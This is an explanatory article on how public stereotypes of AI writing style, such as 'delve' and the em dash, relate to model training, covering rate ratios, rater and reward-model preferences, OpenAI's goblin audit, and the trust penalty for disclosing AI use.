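# How public stereotypes of AI writing style feed back into model training

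## What counts as a sign of AI writing

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have habits of wording and punctuation. Since about 2024, many readers have believed that they can spot AI text by a few of these habits, such as the word "delve", the em dash (—) and the construction "it's not X, it's Y". Once a habit becomes notorious, some users try to keep it out of their text, and some companies try to remove it from their models through training or instructions. The next model may then write differently, while readers still look for the old habit.

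### Tells, stereotypes, fingerprints and watermarks

A *tell* is a word, phrase, punctuation mark or sentence pattern that a model uses much more often than human writers do. The standard example is "delve", which ChatGPT overused in 2023. A rise in a word's use doesn't prove that it is a tell, because words also become more common for other reasons. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in the first months of 2024 in biomedical abstracts from the PubMed database. But "omicron" also rose sharply over the same years because of the COVID-19 variant, and "mash" rose tenfold, though ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore chose 50 words whose rise had no obvious cause, had ChatGPT-3.5 write new versions of 10,000 abstracts from 2020, and kept only the words that appeared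 significantly more often in the new versions than in the originals. Twenty-one of the 50 remained, including "boasts", "showcasing" and "intricate".

"Delve" is a *named* tell, one the public knows and talks about. An *unnamed* tell shows up in measurements, but few readers have noticed it. A July 2026 study by *The Economist*, quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026), found that AI text has fewer commas and semicolons than human text and hardly any parentheses. The shortage of semicolons is an unnamed tell because hardly anyone cites it when accusing a writer of using AI.

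The *public stereotype* is the shared belief about what AI writing looks like, and it can be out of date or wrong for a given model. For example, many people assume ChatGPT wrote any page full of em dashes, but in *The Economist*'s study ChatGPT used markedly fewer than the human writers or any other model, and only Claude used more than the human writers.

A *fingerprint* is the whole statistical pattern of a model's output, which a classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes) can use to recognise the model. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide that volunteer editors maintain for spotting machine-written contributions, gives a few examples of the tendencies that make up a fingerprint. The late-2024 versions of ChatGPT and Grok tended to set a subject in some broader context and to run long, while Gemini and Claude did so less. Grok still overuses "underscore" in 2026, along with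 scientific-sounding words like "causal" and "empirical". Thousands of such tendencies together can point to one model even when each is weak.

A *watermark* is a signal deliberately put into generated text so that software can identify it later. The usual method is to bias the model's choice among almost equally good words according to a secret pattern, which readers will not notice but a program with the key can detect. Google has tried this at scale on Gemini, and users rated the watermarked answers as highly as the others. People sometimes use the word more loosely. In *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026), the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal suggested, as a personal theory, that the em dash might be "a kind of watermark" for AI companies because it advertises how popular their products are. Without evidence that a company planted the dash as a signal, it remains a tell,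 and software cannot determine from the dash alone whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

### The rate ratio

"Much more often" needs a number. The simplest is the *rate ratio*:

rate ratio = (model's uses per 1,000 words) ÷ (human baseline's uses per 1,000 words)

The *human baseline* is the rate at which a chosen sample of human writing uses the feature. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the sample does. A ratio well below 1, as with the missing semicolons, can be as revealing as one well above 1.

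How strongly em dashes suggest AI writing depends on the sample used for comparison. Suppose a model uses 5 em dashes per 1,000 words. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, examined 1,276 essays from 143 Substack newsletters and found about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT's release. The model's rate is five times that, so the dash looks like a strong sign of AI writing. An analysis from McGill University found about 1.6 per 1,000 words in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, which makes the model's rate about three times as high. By early 2026, the Substack essays had nearly five per 1,000 words, about the same as the model.

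The right baseline depends on the question, and each option has a defect. A sample from 2026 probably contains some AI text. A sample from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 avoids that problem but misses any changes in how people write since then. The writers' skill also matters. According to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, models from the years when em dashes were common in AI text used them far more than nonprofessional writers in the same genre, while *The Economist* took professional writers as its standard. A model could use more em dashes than the nonprofessionals but fewer than the professionals, so the two comparisons could give opposite results and both be correct.

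A feature can also have a large rate ratio and still be rare. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, "delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words, or about once in 1.7 million words. A model that used it once in every 20,000 words would have a rate ratio of about 86, but most of its answers would not contain the word. This is one reason to look for clusters of tells.

### Where habits can enter a model

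In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers. One part is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, such as sample chatbot dialogues. Another is *preference training*, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer, or that a second model used in their place rates highly. When this is done with reinforcement learning, the score that the model learns to raise is called the *reward signal*. If the people who compare answers prefer the ones containing "delve", the model learns to use that word.

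A *system prompt* changes a model's output without changing the model itself. It is a set of standing instructions that a company or developer places before the user's first message. An earlier 2026 copy of Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing reproduces part of one from November 2024, which includes an instruction for Claude to format its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses hash marks for headings and asterisks for emphasis. Wikipedia uses a different notation, so these symbols stay visible when people paste chatbot answers into articles. By October 2026, they were among the most common signs of new AI text on the site. This sign comes partly from an instruction and did not have to be trained into the model.

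### How the stereotype formed

"Delve" was the first word to be treated as a sign of AI writing. The earliest dated post that Juzek and Ward cite about its rise in scientific papers is from 30 March 2024, and by 8 April OpenAI had acknowledged on social media that its model overused certain words. Other words soon joined "delve". *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, a Reuters Institute article, opens with "delve", "intricate", "underscore" and "commendable" as hallmarks of ChatGPT's prose.

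The em dash became notorious in 2025. In March, Bloomberg Opinion (2025) reported that the mark had been nicknamed the "ChatGPT hyphen", and raised the worry that detection tools would wrongly flag human writers over their punctuation. Drucker reports that in May 2026 social media users accused Nike of using AI after the company celebrated the tennis player Jannik Sinner with the line "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." The line has an em dash and a version of "it's not X, it's Y", but neither shows who wrote it.

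Wikipedia's AI Cleanup group has tracked machine-written text on the site since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. Its guide, Signs of AI writing, became the best-known catalogue of tells, and most entries include examples from real edits. The editors list inflated claims of importance ("a pivotal moment"), opinions credited to unnamed experts, "serves as" where "is" would do, adjectives in threes, headings with every main word capitalized, and broken markup. They also group overused words by period. They list "delve" for 2023 through mid-2024, the years of GPT-4, but not for later periods. For GPT-6, from mid-2026, they list words such as "clearer", "dependable", "quietly" and "steady", though that entry cites only one review of the model.

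The earlier 2026 copy lists the em dash among the current signs of AI writing. By October 2026 the editors had also moved it to "Historical indicators", with the dates 2022 to September 2026, and added, without citing a source, that the newest models are "hard coded" to avoid it.

Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing is descriptive, and it is advice, not policy. A text can show the signs without any AI involvement because models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia. In the version quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), the editors reassured their colleagues that "No one is taking your em-dashes away." The current text lists indicators that do not work, including perfect grammar and formal or "robotic" prose, and includes a caution that overuse of one word does not extend to its synonyms. The editors also warn against relying too heavily on personal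 judgment. In one study cited in the guide, experienced users of AI identified 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones, while people with little experience did only slightly better than chance. False accusations drive new contributors away. The editors also ask people not to remove the signs while leaving invented facts or bad citations in place, because "that could just make detection harder".

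### The loop as a chain of claims

That last request assumes that a published list of tells also works as a list of things to remove. It does for some readers: Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) recommends the guide for being so specific. The larger idea, that public stereotypes feed back into the models, joins several claims of this sort:

1. Readers notice a habit in AI text and give it a name.
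2. Being noticed has a cost. People trust text with the habit less, or accuse its author of using AI.
3. Users and companies therefore act to remove the habit.
4. Later versions of the model write differently because of this. (Any change in a model family's writing habits from one version to the next is *style drift*.)
5. The stereotype lags behind the models, or moves on to new habits. New tells may also grow while old ones are disappearing, which is *displacement*.
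6. *Attribution*, deciding whether a text came from an AI and if so from which one, gets harder.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence. The causal part of the fourth claim is probably the hardest to establish, because companies change their training data and methods with every version, and a habit can disappear without anyone having tried to remove it. The editors do point to a known attempt to reduce em dashes, in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They also date the decline of "delve" but give no cause for it.

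Descriptions of AI style can lag behind changes in the models. In June 2026 Ocal told Drucker that the models' default use of the em dash had not changed much. In *The Economist*'s figures, published the next month, ChatGPT used em dashes less often than any human writer in the sample. Ocal was speaking of AI in general, and the remark may well have been true of Claude, but a reader who applied it to ChatGPT would have been mistaken.

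The sixth claim does not follow from the fifth. If a model drops em dashes and uses only commas and full stops, that uniformity can itself become a sign of AI writing, and the Wikipedia editors think it already has. They mark part of this claim as lacking a citation, and it seems to conflict with *The Economist*'s finding that AI text has relatively few commas. The editors and *The Economist* may be describing different models.

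Tells also return to models by a second route, through human text. People publish what chatbots write for them, and some pick up the chatbots' phrasing. Later models train on the result. Juzek and Ward foresaw both routes in 2024. They wrote that public awareness of overused words might influence later rounds of human feedback, and that "the language of today" would become training data for future models. The two routes can push a model's rate in opposite directions. Feedback from irritated readers lowers the model's rate, which is the numerator of the rate ratio. The spread of AI phrasing raises the human baseline, which is the denominator, and may later raise the model's rate again through training data. Baselines do seem to be moving. In addition to the evidence from the Substack essays, *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) reports a rise in em dashes across medical preprints. However,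 a rising count alone doesn't show whether people have changed how they write or are pasting in chatbot text.

### A writer who always used em dashes

In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, published on a Stanford computer science site, Miranda (2026) complained of repeatedly hearing that posts with em dashes "sound like AI". Miranda had learned to use the dash from William Zinsser's handbook *On Writing Well* years before ChatGPT, and argued that readers should compare a post with its author's earlier writing.

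The rate ratio supports this. Suppose Miranda's old posts had 6 em dashes per 1,000 words and the suspected model uses 5. The model's ratio is 5 against the Substack essays from before ChatGPT, but 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.8, against Miranda, so a post full of dashes is very slight evidence against the model having written it. The definition of a tell still holds, because a tell describes a model measured against a population of writers. Miranda's critics applied a possibly outdated fact about populations to one person. In these terms, Miranda's "fingerprint" is a single tell. The advice to compare a suspect text with the author's earlier work is closer to real fingerprinting, applied to a human.

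The remedy only works with earlier writing by the same person, ideally from before November 2022, which someone looking at a Nike post does not have. If the person has long used em dashes, the dashes in a new text are not evidence either way, because that person could also have used ChatGPT.

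## How training gives a model its verbal habits

When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote biomedical abstracts, it used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 times per million in the abstracts on PubMed. Juzek and Ward, who compared the two in 2024, call this "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation". A model that had only learned to predict text should use a word about as often as its training text does, at least within one genre. Later evidence points mainly to post-training as the cause, but showing which part of it is responsible has been harder.

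### What the training text can explain

Juzek and Ward worked with the 21 words they had isolated in PubMed, which they call focal words. To find these words, they had ChatGPT summarize each abstract in a couple of sentences and then write a new abstract from that summary alone, so most of the wording had to come from ChatGPT.

Researchers have considered several causes, which could act together: the pre-training text, the sample dialogues used in fine-tuning, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the one that splits text into pieces, the scientific genre of the request, and human feedback.

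OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training text, so Juzek and Ward used stand-ins: PubMed, Wikipedia, preprint abstracts from other sciences, and a collection made up mostly of news. "Delves" was most common in the preprints, at 3.2 per million words, less than a fiftieth of ChatGPT's rate. They concluded that the training text is probably not the cause of the overuse. That seems right for "delves" but less certain for some of the other words. "Boasts" appeared 14 times per million words in the news collection and 5 times in ChatGPT's abstracts. A model that picked up the word from news and used it in scientific prose would overuse it by PubMed's standards, even without post-training.

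A popular theory held that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and reached ChatGPT through African workers who rated its answers. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in the International Corpus of English, a set of samples of English from different countries. But most of those samples have only about a million words, so a word that occurs once or twice per million can easily be missing from one by chance. The theory lacks support, but samples this small could hardly refute it.

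To test the role of architecture, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that have the same architecture but different training. Base has had only pre-training, while Chat has also had fine-tuning and human feedback. They measured each version's per-word entropy on human abstracts and on ChatGPT's, where a higher score means the text is less predictable to the model. Base scored 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's, while Chat scored 1.05 and 0.89. ChatGPT's prose was more predictable than human prose only for Chat, the version with post-training, and architecture can't explain that because both versions have the same one. However, the scores cover whole abstracts, so features other than the focal words may have produced the difference.

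### What raters prefer

Human feedback is a plausible source of these habits. Companies often pay raters little and rush them, and a rushed rater might take an impressive word as a sign of a good answer. Juzek and Ward (2024) tested this with 201 people in India, who chose between pairs of abstracts about the same research. ChatGPT had written both abstracts in each critical pair, one with at least three focal words and the other with none.

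The 607 ratings of these pairs slightly favored the abstracts without focal words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). Juzek and Ward found that participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence (p = 0.023) and had a tiny preference for focal words in the remaining pairs, well within chance (p = 0.651). The experiment thus failed to show that raters like these words. It didn't show that they dislike them either, because forcing ChatGPT to include a word like "surpasses" can spoil an abstract where the word doesn't fit. Some participants may have disliked "delve" because they already knew its reputation, but Juzek and Ward decided to look at those pairs separately only after noticing how many abstracts began that way.

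Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They first gave two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and the post-trained Instruct, the opening halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had each write the rest. Instruct used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for Base, and the verb "underscore" 125 times, against 4. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them more often than the original, human-written second halves of the abstracts did.

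They then had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and threw out every version that contained a notorious word such as "delve" or "realm". They scored each remaining version by how many of Instruct's favoured words it contained, weighted by how much more often Instruct used them than Base did. From these they made 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of one abstract, equal in length, so this time no one had to force a word into a text.

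Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers AI companies hire. Nearly half failed the attention or speed checks. The rest gave 4,039 ratings and chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time. By a chi-square test, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time if they were choosing at random.

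That test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and they report its estimate of 0.524 as highly significant. But they tested that estimate against zero, and a rater with no preference would average 0.5. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, so the preference could be due to chance.

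If the preference is real, it need not be large to matter. In the usual mathematical account of preference training, the difference in reward between two answers A and B is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose A:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(52.4 ÷ 47.6) ≈ 0.096

Training then multiplies the model's original odds of writing A instead of B by

e^((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

where β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 0.1 the odds rise 2.6-fold, and with β = 0.02 they rise about 120-fold. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, and the odds here concern whole abstracts, not single words. Still, a preference too slight for any rater to notice could become obvious in the output.

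In the 2025 experiment, participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. "Nuanced" was not on the list of notorious words, but some readers may already have seen it as a sign of AI writing. Juzek and Ward noticed the difference after the experiment and ask for more data before anyone relies on it.

### Example answers and reward models

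Unlike Base, Llama Instruct has been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward set supervised fine-tuning aside because no one had linked it to overused words, but there is now some reason to consider it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Copying the training text can't explain this, since the models gave 122 different words and "serendipity" ranked only 113th among them by frequency in ordinary English.

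Parikh looked for the origin of such choices in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. After pre-training, none of the model's 199 answers was "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, 14% were, a larger share than for any other word. Preference training then cut this to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of those examples, an imaginary tool returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often. Parikh found only a correlation, however, and two smaller models never gave the word.

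Supervised fine-tuning made OLMo more likely to give the most popular answer among 105 models to questions such as "Name a tree". On 96 such questions, the share of its answers that matched rose from 23% to 54%, and later training stages hardly changed it. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions. When Parikh directly compared the probabilities of the most likely answers, the pre-trained model already ranked the popular one first in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but put more probability on the popular answer. At least for one-word answers, fine-tuning seems to turn an existing preference into the model's usual answer.

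There is evidence that both stages of training contribute to sentence patterns. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin counterpart of "it's not X, it's Y". Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate found in a human sample. The construction is useful when someone believes X or might believe it. In 52.8% of the 307 cases classified, the sentence was correct but the contrast was unnecessary, usually because nothing had suggested X or the answer had already dealt with it. The figure was 33.3% among 33 human uses.

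Peng and colleagues then gave reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, both the original sentences and versions reordered as "Y, not X". Where the contrast was unneeded, three of the five reward models still scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. One of the other two favoured the reordered version. Two chatbots acting as judges also favoured versions that kept the rejected X, by about the same margin whether or not the context called for it. Training on scores like these encourages a model to use the construction without teaching it when the contrast is needed.

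The construction became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in five open model families, and more frequent again after preference training in the two families that had a version from that later stage. The preferred answers in those two families' public training data also contained it more often than the rejected ones, by 15% and 27%. These results are consistent with post-training as the cause, but Peng and colleagues did not retrain a model without the construction, so they can't rule out other changes between stages. In ten of their twelve open models, the construction still ended up less frequent than in the human sample. Whatever makes commercial models use it so much more than people do must be stronger in those companies' training, or absent from the open models' training.

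The English version may also come partly from pre-training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the classical term for self-correction, lists advertising copy, motivational posts and landing pages as likely sources of the pattern. It attributes more of the pattern to human feedback, but acknowledges that it infers this from the research on "delve", without comparing models before and after feedback.

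### Where the em dash came from

No one outside the AI companies knows why chatbots came to overuse the em dash. Any explanation has to account for large differences between models. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, GPT-4o used 4.1 and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.

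The simplest explanation for models' use of the em dash is that they can produce it easily. As Czuma points out, most keyboards have no em dash key, so people often have to take extra steps to type one, while for a model it is just another token, or unit of text. This helps explain why the dash stands out next to casual human writing, but not why a model would use it more often than it appears in the training text, or why Llama, which can produce it just as easily, used none.

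In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke proposed that models picked up the habit of overusing em dashes from old books. GPT-3.5 did not overuse the dash, but GPT-4o, released in 2024, used about ten times as many. Between the two releases, AI companies began scanning printed books for better training text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. If the scanned books were older than the pirated e-books the companies had used before, they would have contained more dashes, because use of the dash peaked around 1860.

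Goedecke calls this hypothesis largely speculation. The dates of OpenAI's scanning and the ages of the books are unknown. Goedecke also wonders why models that learned punctuation from the nineteenth century don't otherwise sound like *Moby-Dick*. The size of the increase is also hard to explain. According to the study of punctuation that Goedecke relies on, dashes peaked at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent prose. Even a model trained only on books from 1860 would use only about a third more dashes than one trained on recent prose, far short of a tenfold rise. Some novels use dashes as often as chatbots do. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* reports one dash every 90 words in *Jane Eyre*, or about 11 per 1,000. But a model would need to learn from such novels in particular, or later training would need to amplify what it had learned.

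Freeburg's theory is that the dash is left over from Markdown, the notation for headings and lists, in which hyphens and rules mark the boundaries between parts of a document. A model told to write plain prose drops the headings and bullet points but can keep the dash, because the dash is also ordinary punctuation. GPT-4.1 behaved this way. When Freeburg forbade Markdown, its formatting disappeared, but its dashes fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6, however, went from 9.1 to 0.2 under the same instruction, which the theory does not predict. Freeburg attributes such differences to post-training and concedes that this makes the theory hard to test, because post-training can then account for any result. Llama 3.1 produced 4 dashes in about 8,200 words before post-training and none after it, which is too few to establish a tendency that later training might amplify.

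The remaining explanation is the preferences of raters and users. Goedecke rejects one version of it, in which African raters brought the dash from their own English, because a collection of Nigerian English had only 0.22 dashes per 1,000 words, less than a tenth of the general rate. But people anywhere might like dashes because they make an answer sound conversational. The best evidence that users like them comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. 99% Invisible reports that he told a podcast host that OpenAI had added more dashes because users liked them, and that by then he thought there were too many. No other explanation is supported by a company's statement. This one also fits the differences between models, since each company collects its own feedback. However, Altman gave no dates, quantities or method, and models could have learned the dash from old books before users rewarded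 it.

### The goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces how goblins, gremlins and other creatures spread through the metaphors of OpenAI's models. It includes dates, quantities and the method, and this is the best-documented case of a tell acquired in training.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked OpenAI to include the word in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen 175% since the release, and the use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

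With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and a second analysis showed where they were concentrated. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, one of which was "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Some of this came from the personality's system prompt, which asked for a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who used language playfully. A prompt can't explain a rise over successive models, though, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words and check how each reward signal had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.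 By rewarding playfulness, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors too.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked the two words over the course of training, with the prompt and without it, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both. The habit had spread to answers that the reward never touched. OpenAI describes how further training can then entrench it:

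1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. The company reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and produces the word even more readily.

OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which was evidence that answers had been reused in training. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

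OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. After the personality was retired, GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave Codex an instruction not to talk about creatures. The rise in GPT-5.5 is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had started it. It is less certain how much the reused answers contributed, because OpenAI has not reported training the same model with and without them.

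### How a narrow reward spreads

The goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but habits trained under one prompt don't always spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under various system prompts and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and in 51% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

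Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how close a prompt keeps the model to its default character. They estimated this closeness from the model's internal activity before training, and found that habits taught under prompts closer to the default tended to spread further. Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. If a model first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt and then had the same training under another prompt, it mentioned them in 73% of answers under the second prompt and 68% elsewhere. Without the first round, the figures were 64% and 0.4%. This may be why the effects of OpenAI's Nerdy reward spread so far. Creature words were already becoming more common in GPT-5.1, so later Nerdy training may have built on a habit that the default character also had. The comparison is limited because Zhao and colleagues used supervised examples and much smaller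 models, while OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward through reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also pass on a trait that makes up very little of the reward. In the experiments of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned from the scores of an AI judge with a particular trait, while a second judge scored the same answers for comparison. This allowed the researchers to divide the reward r into two parts:

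r = c + αs

Here c is the average of the two judges' scores, and s is half the difference between them, which contains the trait. With α = 1, r is the first judge's score. With α = 0, the trait stopped passing to the model in both settings tested, even though s had accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. A company could review such scores, find them sensible, and still train a habit into its model.

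These experiments and OpenAI's audit are good evidence that a reward in one part of training can change how a model writes everywhere. They don't show that every tell began as a reward. In OLMo, for example, "serendipity" arrived with the example answers and faded under reinforcement learning. The goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because the word is rare and one personality produced most of them. Em dashes turn up in nearly every kind of prose, and any reward for a lively or conversational answer might add a few. Even with full access to its training records, OpenAI might find no single signal to remove.

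## Why people and companies want AI text not to look like AI text

OpenAI investigated its model's mentions of goblins after users complained about how GPT-5.1 talked. A student who deletes the em dashes from a chatbot's essay is probably trying to hide that AI wrote it. Both are removing a sign of AI writing, but readers can't tell why from the finished text.

### Three motives for one edit

One way to separate the motives is to ask whether an edit would still be worth making if every reader already knew an AI wrote the text.

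One motive is better prose, which can matter even when readers know that AI wrote the text. An editor of a company report that openly credits Claude might still cut the tenth short, punchy sentence on a page, because ten of them are tiresome whoever wrote them. The blogger cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, suggests that this style makes Claude less useful for writing to discerning readers, and points out that Anthropic's research posts and policy statements avoid it.

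If an edit to make text look less like AI writing would be pointless once readers knew who or what wrote it, the writer is trying to influence what they believe about authorship. This can be innocent. Suppose Miranda had used em dashes for years before ChatGPT, but gave them up because people accused her of using AI to write her posts. Readers would then correctly believe that a person wrote them. Her motive is *avoiding a penalty*, which can apply to someone who has never used a chatbot.

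*Deception* means that the writer wants readers to believe something false about who wrote the text. The clearest cases are commercial. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran an AI detector on 14,419 self-published novels and matched the results to Amazon sales records. Books with substantial amounts of detected AI text sold on a commercial scale and took top ranks from other books, and none of them disclosed any use of AI. The lack of disclosure doesn't prove that anyone disguised the prose, but an author who removes the signs of AI writing from such a novel and sells it under an invented biography is deceiving the buyer.

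Many cases fall between avoiding a penalty and deceiving, because "used AI" can mean anything from proofreading to writing the whole text. If a job applicant has a chatbot fix the grammar of a cover letter and then removes the dashes, the employer will probably believe the applicant wrote the letter, which is mostly true. If the chatbot wrote the letter, the same edit encourages a false belief.

### What a label costs

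*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. In *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Ober (2025) counts more than 5,000 participants across the experiments and gives three of the results. Students' trust fell 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

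Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It also fell among people with favourable attitudes to technology, though by less.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann describe a follow-up experiment in which they asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Some participants saw that the director had drafted the notice with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other, a difference of 0.46 times the typical spread of individual scores (d = 0.46). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.05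 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negligible or large. People may also care unusually strongly that a human takes the trouble to write a dismissal.

The participants who saw ChatGPT also rated the director's practices as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that seeing AI use as unusual causes the other doubts, though their experiment can't establish this. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as using AI at work becomes ordinary.

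Readers also mark down the text itself when they believe AI was involved. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Readers who believed AI had been involved gave ratings 6.2% lower on average, even when the content was identical, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research, gives an average effect of d = 0.24 and counts 14 of the 16 effects as negative and significant. An effect of that size is small, meaning that a randomly chosen reader who believed in a human author would have about a 57% chance of giving a higher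 rating than a randomly chosen reader who believed AI was involved.

The researchers finished these experiments in June 2024, before the em dash became notorious, so the penalty does not depend on the current stereotype. The penalty also affects what people do. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports eight studies by Patil and Rice, published in June 2026, in which disclosing AI use in advertisements cut the click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points, and by more for handmade products.

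All of this research concerns people who were told about the AI. A tell only makes them suspect it. If the penalty grows in proportion to suspicion, then

cost of a tell ≈ (rise in the reader's belief that AI wrote the text) × (penalty when the reader is sure)

Suppose a row of em dashes raises a reader's belief that a text is AI-written from 20% to 50%, and certainty would lower the reader's rating by 6.2%. The dashes then lower the rating by about 1.9%. The disclosure experiments measure only the effect of certainty. The dashes' effect on belief must vary enormously between readers, and it changes whenever the stereotype does.

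### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

Some experiments find no penalty for crediting a story to AI. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and gave each participant one of them. The byline named "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", named Claude, or was missing. Among the 254 participants who passed the checks, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no byline. None of the differences was statistically significant.

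This result is consistent with the larger study. The gap between the human and Claude labels is d ≈ 0.14, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.45, which includes the larger study's 0.24. Readers with negative attitudes to AI were more willing to recommend a story with the human label, while those with positive attitudes showed no such preference.

Persuasion is a stronger exception. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that result for policy messages. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a label on a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 with it, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points (d = 0.15) in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it didn't make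 them like the chatbot much less or feel noticeably more manipulated. They may have learned little from it, since anyone typing to a chatbot probably knows what it is.

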